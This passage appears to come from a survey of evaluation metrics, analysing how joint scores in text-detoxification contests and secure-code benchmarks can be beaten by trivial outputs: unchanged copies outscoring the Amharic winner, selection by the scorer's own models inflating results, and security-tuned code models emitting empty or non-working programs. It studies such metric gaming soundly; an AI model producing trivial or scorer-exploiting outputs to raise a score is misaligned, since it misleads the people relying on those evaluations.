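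Suppose unrelated sentences always get a small similarity score, but a lower one than any UNMT output that passes the other two tests. Then UNMT would win on roughly 40% of sentences and the trivial system on 32%, with ties on the rest. The difference is much clearer in average J, where UNMT scores 20.0 and the trivial system 7.3. A similarity cut-off that unrelated sentences fail would remove most of the trivial system's wins.

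Researchers can also rank the systems on each metric and add up the ranks, which avoids putting the metrics on a common scale. This method gives a strange result when applied to the separate averages on the Shakespeare dataset.

| System | ACC rank | SIM rank | FL rank | Sum (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRAP | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Copy | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| DLSM | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| UNMT | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
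| Copy-or-retrieve | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |

Rank sums place the copy system second on Shakespeare, ahead of two systems that attempt the task. On the formality dataset, it ties with UNMT for second place and beats DLSM. The copy-or-retrieve system comes last on both datasets, so rank sums reward pure copying but not a mixture of copying and retrieval. Ranks discard the size of each gap, so the copy system's ACC of only 9.6 on Shakespeare hurts it no more than coming last by a fraction of a point would. The geometric mean of the same averages puts the copy system last.

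## How an unchanged copy can still win under a joint score

Multiplying an output's scores penalizes an unchanged copy only if at least one of the copy's scores is close to zero. In the 2025 TextDetox contest none of them was, and in one of the fifteen languages a program that returned its input unchanged outscored the overall winner.

Entrants to the TextDetox contest build systems that rewrite toxic sentences in neutral language. *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), a web page from the contest's host, PAN, includes an example in which "what a chicken cr*p excuse for a reason" becomes "what a bad excuse for a reason". The organisers chose sentences in which swear words surround a neutral message, so a good rewrite often keeps most of the words. Their website, TextDetox, lists the joint score J as the main ranking metric in every edition.

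### The 2025 formula

Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, describe a test set of 600 toxic sentences in each of 15 languages. For n sentences, the score is

J = (1/n) × the sum over all sentences of TOX × SIM × FL

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

TOX, the style score, is based on a classifier's estimate of the probability that the output is toxic. An output rated more toxic than the input gets 0, and one rated less toxic than the human reference gets 1.

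SIM compares embeddings of the output with those of both the input and the reference. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, the paper on the winning system, give the weights:

SIM = 0.4 × cos(input, output) + 0.6 × cos(reference, output)

FL comes from XCOMET, a neural network originally designed to evaluate machine translation. It looks at the input, the output and the reference together.

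A copy never triggers the rule that sets TOX to 0, because it is exactly as toxic as its input. Its cosine similarity with the input is 1, which gives it 0.4 on SIM before the reference is considered.

### Where the copy beat real systems

The organisers included the copy system as a baseline. They ranked systems separately on nine languages with training data, including Amharic, and on six new languages without it, including Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English) and Tatar.

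| System | Nine languages | Amharic | Six new languages | Hinglish | Tatar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.854 | 0.742 | 0.847 | 0.781 | 0.825 |
| Dang and D'Elia (winner) | 0.685 | 0.446 | 0.643 | 0.511 | 0.556 |
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 0.637 | 0.412 | 0.579 | 0.333 | 0.468 |
| Copy | 0.475 | 0.461 | 0.482 | 0.419 | 0.510 |

The copy came last on average over the nine languages, but in Amharic it beat ten of the 14 submitted systems in the published ranking, including the winner. The three that beat it all used versions of mT0, a model that the organisers had also supplied as a baseline. The remaining system, SVATS, had the same Amharic scores as the copy on every metric, so it had probably returned its input unchanged.

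The copy also beat GPT-4 and six submitted systems in Hinglish, and GPT-4 and eight submitted systems in Tatar. Its average over the six new languages was higher than one submitted system's average of 0.471.

Copying could have changed who won. MetaDetox scored 0.415 in Amharic and came second on the nine-language average, 0.0002 behind the winner. If it had returned every Amharic sentence unchanged, its average would have risen from 0.685 to 0.690, enough for first place.

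Dang and D'Elia's system generates three candidate rewrites and keeps the one with the highest J. If the unchanged input were among the candidates, a system that selects this way would sometimes choose it, even if no one intended that.

### Why the product did not penalize the copy

The three factors for Amharic show how the copy came out ahead.

| System | Style | Similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
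| Human references | 1.000 | 0.873 | 0.846 | 0.742 |
| Copy | 0.730 | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.461 |
| Dang and D'Elia | 0.895 | 0.714 | 0.677 | 0.446 |
| GPT-4 | 0.699 | 0.780 | 0.740 | 0.412 |

The copy fails the task completely, but the lowest score in its product is still 0.73. The winner scores 23% higher than the copy on style, but 12% lower on similarity and 11% lower on fluency. Multiplying the scores puts the winner about 3% behind the copy.

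The similarity score barely separates a copy from a human rewrite. The copy's score of 0.81 and the two weights imply that the average cosine between an Amharic input and its reference is about 0.68. The reference therefore scores 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6, or 0.87, only 0.06 more than the copy. This small gap isn't a flaw in the metric, because a good rewrite should stay close to its input, but it means that almost all of the penalty for copying has to come from the style score.

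The same holds in the other languages. The copy has a higher similarity score than the winner in all fifteen, and a higher fluency score in thirteen. The copy's style score ranges from 0.516 in Ukrainian and French to 0.744 in Italian, so even a perfect style score would be less than twice as high.

GPT-4's style score in Amharic is lower than the copy's, probably because any output rated more toxic than its input gets 0. If the classifier judges Amharic poorly, it will sometimes rate a harmless rewrite as slightly more toxic than the original, whereas an unchanged copy gets the same rating as the original.

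### The 2024 contest had a lower floor

The copy's score is a floor in the sense that any entrant can reach it without doing the task. A year earlier it was much lower. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, used the same kind of product with different factors:

J = (1/n) × the sum over all sentences of STA × SIM × ChrF

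STA was the classifier's estimate of how non-toxic the output was, with no comparison to the input or the reference. SIM was the cosine similarity between input and output, which is 1 for a copy. ChrF, which was used as a proxy for fluency, measures how many short character sequences the output shares with the reference.

In 2024, the unchanged copy averaged 0.126 over the nine languages and ranked last of 35 entries. The best system scored 0.523 and the human references 0.608, almost five times the copy's score. In 2025, the references scored only 1.8 times as much as the copy.

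The 2024 tables do not list the copy's style score, but we can estimate it. The copy's SIM is 1, so its J is roughly its style score times its ChrF. Its ChrF should be close to that of the contest's Delete baseline, which only removes words on a list of toxic terms. In English, Delete had a ChrF of 0.691 and the copy had a J of 0.061, so the copy's style score was about 0.09.

| Language | Copy's J, 2024 | Copy's J, 2025 | Style, 2024 (estimated) | Style, 2025 |
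|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.061 | 0.353 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Ukrainian | 0.032 | 0.442 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Arabic | 0.294 | 0.564 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Amharic | 0.217 | 0.461 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

In English, the higher floor comes entirely from the style score, since the product of the other two factors fell from about 0.69 in 2024 to 0.66 in 2025. In Amharic, replacing ChrF with XCOMET also raised the copy's score, since Delete's ChrF was only 0.486.

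The 2025 style scores are close to the midpoint between the 2024 estimates and 1. For English, the midpoint of 0.09 and 1 is 0.545, and the published score is 0.533. In six of the nine languages, the two figures differ by less than 0.015. We would expect this if half of the 2025 score came from something a copy always satisfies and the other half from the classifier's probability. The match is only rough evidence, because the organisers also retrained the classifier between the two contests.

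Dang and D'Elia give a style formula of this kind. It averages the output's non-toxicity with a second term that, as printed, is 1 when the output is at least as toxic as the reference. This contradicts the formula's stated purpose, and it means an unchanged copy would nearly always get full marks on that half of the score.

But the contest can't have used exactly the printed formula. Under that formula, a human reference would score 1.0 only if the classifier were certain that the reference was harmless, yet the references score 1.0 in every language in the results tables. The two rules in the organisers' paper explain the references' scores but not why the copy never scored below 0.516.

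An unchanged copy can score well without any half credit if the classifier fails to recognise toxic input. In 2024, the copy beat 16 of the 31 submitted systems in Amharic, as well as the organisers' fine-tuned mT5 model, which scored 0.157. By the estimate above, the classifier gave unchanged toxic Amharic sentences an average non-toxicity score of about 0.45.

The floor also matters for entrants who attempt only some of the languages. CodaLab's submission page, *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox 2024)* (2024), instructed them to copy the toxic sentences for the languages they skipped. An entrant who matched the best English score and copied everything else would have averaged 0.19 under the 2024 formula and 0.52 in 2025.

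### Half credit for "equally toxic"

The organisers published a second ranking in 2025, based on a language-model judge. They trained a version of Llama to compare the toxicity of each output with that of its input. An output gets 1 if it is less toxic than the input, 0.5 if it is equally toxic and 0 if it is more toxic. Another version of Llama judges whether the meaning is the same. Fluency still comes from XCOMET, because they found no language model that judged it well enough.

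A copy gets 0.5 for style and 1 for similarity, so its J is half its fluency score. In Amharic, that is 0.5 × 1 × 0.76 = 0.38. The copy's J averaged 0.432 on the nine languages and 0.429 on the six new ones. On the same two sets, the best submitted systems averaged 0.812 and 0.722, and the human references averaged 0.822 and 0.783.

The copy did not beat GPT-4 in any language in this ranking. In Amharic, Dang and D'Elia's system had a J of 0.614, with a style score of 0.943 against the copy's 0.5 and a similarity score only slightly lower than the copy's. But the copy still scored more than half as high as a human rewrite on average, and it beat or tied two submitted systems in Amharic.

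The 2024 contest based its final ranking on human ratings, which used the same scale for style. Raters saw the input and output in random order and chose the more offensive text, or neither, which the organisers converted to 0.5. Raters also judged whether the two texts had the same meaning, and an output passed on fluency if they rated it at least as fluent as its input. If raters were perfectly consistent, an unchanged copy would get 0.5 for style, 1 for meaning and 1 for fluency, giving a joint score of 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5.

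The published human ratings leave out the copy system, so its automatic score of 0.126 can't be compared with a human-rated one. A human-rated score of 0.5 would have tied it with gangopsa, a submitted system that averaged 0.500, and placed it above the Backtranslation baseline at 0.411. Backtranslation translates each sentence into English, detoxifies it and translates it back.

Gangopsa's Chinese output gives some idea of how people would have rated a copy. Its similarity to the input was 0.999 and its automatic J was 0.069, the same as the copy's, so it was probably almost unchanged. Raters gave it 0.511 for style, 1.000 for meaning and 0.730 for fluency. The fluency score may be low because raters judged each text on its own and could rate the same sentence differently the second time.

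Under human evaluation, the unchanged copy's J was 0.373, well below 0.5 but more than five times its score in the 2024 automatic ranking. It was also higher than the scores of four other systems submitted for Chinese.

### Judging style as pass or fail

One remedy is a pass-or-fail style score, like those that Krishna, Nathani and colleagues used for Hindi and other languages. A cut-off of 0.5 should fail most English copies, but it would help much less in Amharic. If the classifier is confident about each sentence but wrong about many, an average non-toxicity of 0.45 means about 45% of the copies would still pass.

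Their relative test, which compares the output with its input, avoids this problem because it fails every copy, however bad the classifier is. Applying the same rule to the language-model judge would mean scoring "equally toxic" as 0 instead of 0.5.

The published averages give an estimate of the effect on real systems. If the judge never rates an output as more toxic than its input, an average style score of s means that a share 2s − 1 of the outputs are less toxic. If only those outputs earned credit, GPT-4's style score in Amharic would fall from 0.662 to 0.324, and its J from 0.48 to about 0.24. Dang and D'Elia's J would fall only from 0.61 to about 0.58. Much of GPT-4's current score could therefore come from outputs that were no less toxic than their inputs.

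A pass-or-fail comparison based on classifier probabilities also needs a minimum difference. Otherwise an entrant could change a comma, and any output whose toxicity score happened to fall by 0.001 would pass.

### No credit for unchanged text

The organisers could also score any output identical to its input 0, because every input in the contest is toxic and an unchanged sentence is always a failure. But this rule would penalise correct answers in tasks where some inputs already have the target style, such as making a mixed set of emails polite.

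The 2024 human ranking had a similar effect for teams that skipped languages. One entrant, dkenco, has the same automatic scores as the copy in seven of the nine languages, which raised its automatic average to 0.163. It has no human scores for those seven languages, and each counts as 0 in its human average of 0.119.

The rule would also catch systems that change very little. In Japanese, the Delete baseline had a list of only 328 toxic terms. Its J was 0.441, compared with 0.440 for the copy, and the language-model judge gave it 0.501 for style. It had evidently left almost every sentence unchanged.

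But a system can easily evade an exact-match rule by adding a full stop, just as adding a carbon atom was enough to make a known molecule count as new. Ignoring punctuation and capital letters would stop the simplest versions of this trick, but a system could still replace one word with a synonym.

### Rescaling against the copy

A third option keeps the metrics and changes how the results are reported. The rescaled score is

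(J − J of the copy) / (J of the references − J of the copy)

The copy then scores 0 and the human references score 1. The following figures are calculated from the published automatic scores; the organisers did not report them.

| Language | Copy | Dang and D'Elia | References | Dang and D'Elia, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.353 | 0.734 | 0.822 | 0.81 |
| Ukrainian | 0.442 | 0.799 | 0.899 | 0.78 |
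| German | 0.572 | 0.798 | 0.936 | 0.62 |
| Italian | 0.653 | 0.784 | 0.918 | 0.49 |
| Tatar | 0.510 | 0.556 | 0.825 | 0.15 |
| Amharic | 0.461 | 0.446 | 0.742 | −0.05 |

After rescaling, the winner scores just below 0 in Amharic, while MetaDetox, the best English system, scores 0.83. Rescaling also changes comparisons between languages. The winner's raw score is higher in Italian than in English, but a program that returns its input unchanged would earn much of the Italian score. Over the nine languages, the winner's raw average is 80% of the references' average, but its average rescaled score is only 0.52.

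Rescaling cannot change the order of the systems within a language, because it applies the same subtraction and division to every score. The copy still beats the winner in Amharic. Rescaling makes the failure visible by giving MetaDetox a negative Amharic score, −0.16, but MetaDetox still has an incentive to copy its Amharic inputs, because doing so would raise that score to 0.

Setting negative scores to 0 would remove this particular gain, but it would also change who wins the contest. The winner and MetaDetox both average about 0.52 under the current scoring, with the winner slightly ahead. The change would put MetaDetox in front, 0.53 to 0.52, because it did worse in Amharic and so would benefit more.

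The method also becomes unstable when the references score only slightly higher than the copy. In the language-model judge's Hebrew results, the references have a J of 0.528 and the copy has 0.407. Dang and D'Elia's 0.681 would become 2.26, mostly because the references score so low.

Rescaling each sentence's style score before multiplying would address the incentive to copy. If the classifier gives the input a non-toxicity of a and the output b, the style score could be (b − a) / (1 − a), with negative values set to 0. An output that raises non-toxicity from 0.4 to 0.7 would get 0.5. A copy would get 0 on every sentence, so its product would also be 0, whatever its similarity and fluency. The score would be unstable for sentences that the classifier already rates as harmless, because 1 − a is close to zero and a tiny change in b would have a large effect. The organisers would have to drop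 those sentences or have people judge them.

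## Errors in the metrics and agreement with human judges

Every metric in a joint score makes mistakes, as the toxicity classifier did in Amharic. An output must pass every metric to earn full credit, so the mistakes compound.

### How errors compound

Suppose three pass-or-fail metrics are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. A perfect output passes all three only if every metric is right, which happens 73% of the time (0.9³). An output that fails exactly one criterion, such as an unchanged copy, passes all three only if the metric for that criterion is wrong and the other two are right, which happens 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9).

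If a share g of a system's outputs is perfect and the rest fail one criterion, its expected score is 0.081 + 0.648g. A flawless system gets 0.73, and a system with no perfect outputs gets 0.08. Classifier errors are also why the human references for Shakespeare had a J of only 70.5 out of 100 in the 2020 experiment.

Errors like these do not change the expected ranking, since a higher g always gives a higher score. But they shrink the differences between systems by about a third, so a researcher needs more than twice as many test sentences to detect the same difference. They also make a pass weak evidence of quality when good outputs are rare. If 10% of a system's outputs are good and the rest fail one criterion, half of the outputs that pass are bad, because good outputs that pass (0.1 × 0.729) and bad outputs that pass (0.9 × 0.081) each make up about 7.3% of the total.

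If the errors are correlated, the pass rates change. The Fréchet limits give the possible range.

| Criteria the output fails | Pass rate, independent errors | Possible range | Pass rate if all three metrics err on the same outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 70% to 90% | 90% |
| One | 8.1% | 0% to 10% | 0% |
| Two | 0.9% | 0% to 10% | 0% |
| All three | 0.1% | 0% to 10% | 10% |

Shared errors make the joint score more accurate for good outputs and for copies, but they also let through far more outputs that fail completely. They are likely when two metrics use the same model or are computed from the same texts. For example, XCOMET compares the output with the input and the reference, so its fluency score also depends on meaning.

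So far, each metric has been equally accurate for every system. Suppose instead that a similarity metric wrongly rejects 10% of light edits and 40% of thorough rewrites, and that the other metrics are perfect. A system that makes a correct light edit on 80% of sentences and fails on the rest scores 72%. A system that rewrites every sentence thoroughly and correctly scores only 60%, and a larger test set would not correct this ranking.

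### Why similarity metrics penalise a change of style

Similarity metrics are prone to this kind of error because changing the style means changing the text. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, argue that a metric must take the requested style into account, because otherwise it cannot distinguish a change of style from a mistake in the content.

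In one of their examples, the task is to make the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" more positive. A correct rewrite is "The Great Presidents of China and Brazilian strengthen important ties over lunch". A wrong one has the Chinese president enjoying lunches with "the Brazilian first lady". The wrong rewrite keeps six of the headline's seven words, compared with three for the correct one.

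Pauli and colleagues built a test set of 500 rewrites on this principle. Each source sentence has one rewrite that changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and another that stays closer to the original wording but swaps, drops or invents a piece of information. The researchers wrote 100 by hand, for sentiment and detoxification. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate the other 400, which make headlines catchier, emails more polite, requests more persuasive or informal sentences formal. Three workers rated each rewrite from 1 to 5 for style and for content. They agreed fairly well on content, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement).

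The next table gives each metric's correlation with human ratings of content on this test set and on five existing datasets of system outputs. The metrics compare each rewrite with its source sentence.

| Metric | Existing datasets, average | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (word embeddings) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT (trained on human ratings) | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 as a judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |
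| Cosine of LaBSE embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 |

On the existing datasets, BERTScore and BLEURT did slightly better than the language-model judge, although only the judge was given the target style. Pauli and colleagues suggest this is because successful rewrites in those datasets happened to stay close to their sources, while failed ones did not, so a metric could agree with people by measuring only closeness to the source. Human-written rewrites do not reveal this problem either, because they seldom contain serious mistakes.

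The new test set deliberately breaks the link between closeness and quality, which explains some of the low correlations. BLEU's correlation of −0.82 on the sentiment examples shows that it can fail badly, but doesn't measure its usual performance. The result still matters for detoxification because the TextDetox contests also use LaBSE to measure similarity. On the 50 detoxification examples, LaBSE's correlation with human ratings was −0.13, which is not significantly different from zero, and the Llama judge's was 0.72.

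Pauli and colleagues also propose a metric that needs less computation and takes the style into account. A small language model estimates the probability of each word piece in the output under three instructions: rewrite the source in the target style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The metric takes the highest of the three probabilities for each word piece, then averages their logarithms over the output. A word piece lowers the score only if it is unlikely under all three instructions. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this metric had a correlation of 0.57 on the new test set, but close to zero on the sentiment examples.

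An unchanged copy should score well on this metric, as on any measure of content, because the model assigns high probability to the source's words when prompted to repeat the source.

### A combination can be worse than its parts

Mukherjee and colleagues chose the best older metric for each of the three criteria and tested whether the geometric mean of their scores agrees with people's overall ratings. The correlation with human ratings was 0.32 for English sentiment transfer and −0.04 for English detoxification. The Hindi and Bengali results fell between these two.

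The separate metrics did better on their own criteria. For English sentiment, the style classifier correlated at 0.51 with ratings of style, and cosine similarity correlated at 0.54 with ratings of content. Perplexity correlated only weakly with ratings of fluency, never above 0.17 in any language or task. A geometric mean gives an unreliable metric as much weight as a reliable one, and a metric that varies as widely as perplexity can dominate the result.

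Newer metrics raised the correlation with human ratings to between 0.38 and 0.59, although Mukherjee and colleagues chose those metrics using the same ratings. GPT-4, prompted directly for an overall rating, reached 0.62 to 0.78.

### Scoring translations one sentence at a time

A joint score needs a value from each metric for every output, but translation researchers usually compute BLEU and ChrF by pooling counts over a whole test set. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* examines whether pooling is better. It uses 492 sets of translation results from a 2023 contest, covering 147 language pairs. Detailed human ratings were available for only three pairs, and simpler ones, called direct assessments, for eight.

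The paper compares three methods by their correlation with human ratings, shown below. The first two columns use pooled counts, from the full test set or from 1,000 random resamples of it. The last column averages the scores of individual sentences.

| Metric and ratings | Pooled, full test set | Pooled, average of resamples | Average of sentence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, detailed ratings | 0.425 | 0.762 | 0.776 |
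| ChrF, detailed ratings | 0.392 | 0.804 | 0.806 |
| BLEU, direct assessments | −0.006 | 0.456 | 0.729 |
| ChrF, direct assessments | 0.285 | 0.793 | 0.802 |

The paper's two columns of pooled scores should be nearly identical, because drawing many random samples from a test set, pooling each one and averaging the results should give almost the same score as pooling the full set. But the average BLEU across systems was 0.29 for the full test sets and 0.43 for the resamples. The paper still concludes that researchers should stop pooling, on the grounds that it gives long sentences too much weight.

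The paper also found that pooling a whole test set was about as informative as scoring a single sentence, which is hard to believe. Both results suggest an error in how it computed the pooled scores. If the resampled figures are closer to the truth, averaging by sentence clearly beats pooling only for BLEU with direct assessments. Either way, sentence scores did no worse than pooled ones, which is reassuring for anyone using BLEU or ChrF in a joint score.

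Averaging BLEU by sentence does not combine it with the other criteria, so a mixture of copies and random sentences could still get a high score.

### The old and new detoxification scores

Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, compared joint scores with human ratings from the 2024 TextDetox contest. Native speakers had rated 20 systems on 100 toxic sentences in each of nine languages, which gave 16,600 pairs of inputs and outputs. The study tested three products:

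| Score | Style | Similarity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Probability that the output is non-toxic | LaBSE, output against input | ChrF |
| New | The same probability, adjusted using the input and the reference | LaBSE, 0.4 for the input and 0.6 for the reference | XCOMET-lite |
| Simplified | As in the new score | None | XCOMET-lite |

The old score had the lowest correlation with human ratings in all nine languages. The new score had the highest correlation in Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi and Russian. The simplified score did slightly better than the new one in Chinese, English, Spanish and Ukrainian, probably because XCOMET already partly measures similarity in meaning.

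The new similarity metric did not account for all of the improvement. In five languages, the old metric, which compared the output with the input, agreed better with human ratings on its own than the new one did, perhaps because raters also compared the output with the input and never saw the reference. The other two changes helped more consistently. The new style metric was better in every language except English, and ChrF had almost no correlation with human fluency ratings in seven of the nine languages.

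#### How the new score relates to the 2025 contest

The new score closely matches the organisers' description of the one used in the 2025 contest. Both scores use XCOMET, the same similarity weights and the same two special rules for style.

However, those two rules do not explain the copy's high style scores in the contest, so the organisers may have used an extra rule, perhaps the half credit in the formula Dang and D'Elia give. If so, the study validated a slightly different score from the one used to rank the entries, and the difference matters most for copies.

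#### Why a high correlation is not enough

Amharic is one of the languages where the new score agreed most closely with human ratings, yet in the 2025 contest an unchanged copy of the input outscored the overall winner in Amharic. These results are compatible because people rated only the systems built to do the task, not the copy baseline.

Adding the copy baseline would not have changed the correlation much, because its 900 outputs would have made up about 5% of the data. A score could be wrong about every copy and still correlate well with human judgments overall. Researchers therefore need to check separately where the score ranks degenerate systems.

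The results for similarity also depend on which outputs researchers test. Protasov and colleagues found that in most of the nine languages, their LaBSE metric agreed with people better than six prompted language models did. On the test set by Pauli and colleagues, LaBSE did not correlate with people's ratings, while a language model did very well. Ordinary contest outputs contain few fluent rewrites that stay close to the original wording while changing a crucial fact.

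Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, identify another weakness of correlations. They studied 32 metrics in ten languages, on a task in which a system rewrites one text in the style of another. For each language, they trained a model to predict human ratings from a metric's scores, then measured its average error on new examples, E. They compared this with the error from always guessing the mean rating, E₀, and with a typical human rater's error, E_H:

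quality = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E_H)

A metric's quality score is 0 if it is no better than the constant guess and 1 if it is as good as one human rater. LaBSE had an average correlation of only 0.07 with ratings of style, but its quality score was 0.43, higher than that of every language-model judge. Part of the reason is that its correlation was positive in most languages but strongly negative in Japanese and Frisian, so the average hid a useful signal. A model that used all the metrics together scored 0.78.

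A combination fitted to human ratings can therefore work much better than a fixed formula. But while the constant guess is a trivial metric, the study included no trivial systems. All its rewrites came from language models attempting the task, so even a quality of 1 would not show that a metric can detect copies.

### Choosing outputs with the scorer's own models

A system can generate several candidate rewrites and submit the one with the best score. This helps if the score is accurate, but it also favours candidates that the metrics wrongly accept.

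The earlier example with three metrics, each 90% accurate, shows both effects. Suppose each candidate has a 10% chance of being good and otherwise fails one criterion. The system submits a candidate that passes all three metrics if there is one, and a random candidate otherwise.

| Candidates per sentence | Submitted outputs that pass | Submitted outputs that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% |
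| 3 | 38% | 21% |
| 180 | 100% | 50% |

Selection improves the outputs, but it raises the score faster than the quality. Even if a system never produced a good candidate, 180 attempts would raise its score from 8% to almost 100%.

The calculation assumes that each metric's errors are independent across candidates. Real metrics often repeat an error on similar texts. This limits the inflation, but if a classifier does not recognise a regional insult, candidates that keep it will score higher on similarity. Dang and D'Elia found that their system repeatedly left one South American vulgarity in its Spanish outputs, although they did not trace this to the selection step.

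*The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (Alimova, Monogov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tatar system that generates 180 candidates per sentence. The system ranks them with a toxicity classifier from the contest and LaBSE, the same kinds of models that supply two of the three factors in the final score. Its joint score on the contest's Tatar sentences was 0.695, the highest of any automatic system in the paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.636 and the human references 0.825.

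The system scored 0.054 higher than Gemini on style and 0.029 higher on similarity, but only 0.006 higher on fluency, the one factor it did not use for selection. We would expect this pattern if selection raised the score, but the system also had special training on Tatar. Alimova and colleagues do not report the system's score without selection or any human ratings of its outputs.

In the 2025 contest, Dang and D'Elia went further by selecting outputs with the full joint score, which uses the human reference. A moderator using such a system on new posts would have no reference, so the system could not select outputs this way.

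The organisers' second ranking is a partial check, because it judged style and meaning with language models trained on human ratings. Dang and D'Elia report that their system fell from first to third in both groups of languages, but this ranking places the human references first, so the system dropped only one place among the entries. Over all fifteen languages it still had the highest average of any entry, 0.767, ahead of MetaDetox at 0.764. Most of its advantage therefore did not depend on the original style and similarity metrics, although the second ranking still used XCOMET for fluency.

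The language-model judge may have accepted too many Amharic outputs. Its scores imply that it accepted about 96% of the system's Amharic outputs as keeping the meaning. Dang and D'Elia reviewed 150 outputs in each language and found that roughly 30% of the Amharic ones were ungrammatical or made no sense. Those that made no sense could not have kept the meaning, though some of the ungrammatical ones may have.

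Neither paper shows whether selection improves human ratings. It may not, because in the molecule experiments by Renz and colleagues, the score that guided the search rose faster than scores from other classifiers. Researchers could test this for detoxification by asking people to compare the selected rewrite with a random one from the same candidates.

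## The same problem in tests of code, agents and safety

An empty program has no security holes, and a chatbot that refuses every request never helps anyone do harm. Both are useless but get full marks on a test that measures only safety. If researchers average safety and usefulness separately, a system can score well on safety in some tasks and on usefulness in others, as the copy-or-retrieve system did with meaning and style.

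### Programs that are secure because they do nothing

Researchers who train language models to write safer code have often measured security without checking that the same code works. The security rate used for SVEN, one such training method, is the share of secure programs among the distinct programs that compile. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) shows an output from a SVEN-trained model that has no vulnerabilities but does nothing, because it contains only comments.

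Fu and colleagues built CodeGuard+, a set of 91 programming tasks with unit tests that check whether the code works. SVEN training raised one model's security rate from 53.7% to 71.9%. But the share of its programs that were both secure and working rose only from 26.1% to 29.1%, and the share that worked, secure or not, fell by about 7 points.

Their joint score is called secure-pass@k. Suppose a model writes n programs for a task and s of them pass both the unit tests and the security check. The score estimates the chance that at least one of k programs passes both:

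secure-pass@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. For k = 1, a task's score is s/n. A program counts toward s only if it passes both checks. If a researcher checked separately whether any of the k programs worked and whether any was secure, a working but vulnerable program and an empty program would together satisfy both checks.

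SafeCoder is a second training method. Its developers tested function on one set of tasks and security on another, and the trained model wrote much more secure code and seemed to lose no ability. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) then tested both properties on the same 119 tasks, all of which involve a security risk. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
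|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 30.8% | 13.8% | 45% |
| CodeLlama 7B with SafeCoder | 15.4% | 7.4% | 48% |

SafeCoder halved the number of good programs but barely changed how often a working program was secure. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model learned to avoid security-sensitive operations. Ordinary programming puzzles rarely involve such operations, so the separate functionality test did not reveal the loss.

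Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) found similar behaviour when they tested four hardening methods, including SVEN and SafeCoder, in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. The methods often deleted the vulnerable lines or produced code unrelated to the task. In one case, only an import and a function declaration remained.

A joint rate can also show that a gain in function is worth less than it seems. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) steers a model's internal activations while it writes code. Adding this steering to an earlier method from Fu and colleagues raised the share of working programs by 6.9 percentage points on average, but the joint rate, the share that were both working and secure, rose by only 1.8. The share of programs that worked but were insecure therefore grew by about 5 points.

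Some researchers subtract the joint rate from the functional rate and call the difference the functionality-security gap. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports this gap for 32 models on the CWEval tasks. For the newest flagship models, the gap ranged from 13 points (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

The gap measures how much working code is insecure, but it ranks models poorly because a model whose code never works has a gap of zero. SafeCoder cut CodeLlama's gap from 17 points to 8 while making the model worse. Between Google's first and newest flagship models, the functional rate rose from 69% to 94% and the joint rate rose by about as much, so the gap barely changed despite the large improvement.

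### Current coding agents

Agents are language models that carry out tasks by using tools, for example to edit files or run programs. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on adding features to real software projects. The best agent produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 450 tasks derived from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions describe what the software should do and never mention security. Hidden tests check function and security separately. The geometric means in the table are calculated from the first two columns.

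| Model | Works | Secure | Both | Geometric mean of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.3% | 25.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 25.8% | 24.7% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 46.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 19.3% | 18.0% | 37.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 18.2% | 16.4% | 40.8% |

The geometric mean ranks Kimi-K3 above DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but DeepSeek produced more programs that passed both the function and security tests, 81 to 74. If the two test results were independent, DeepSeek would have passed both on about 64 tasks and Kimi on about 75. DeepSeek did better than that because its failures overlapped, with 112 of its programs failing both tests, compared with 29 of Kimi's. The lead of seven tasks may be due to chance, but the example shows that averaging each test separately can change the order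 of current models as well as trivial ones.

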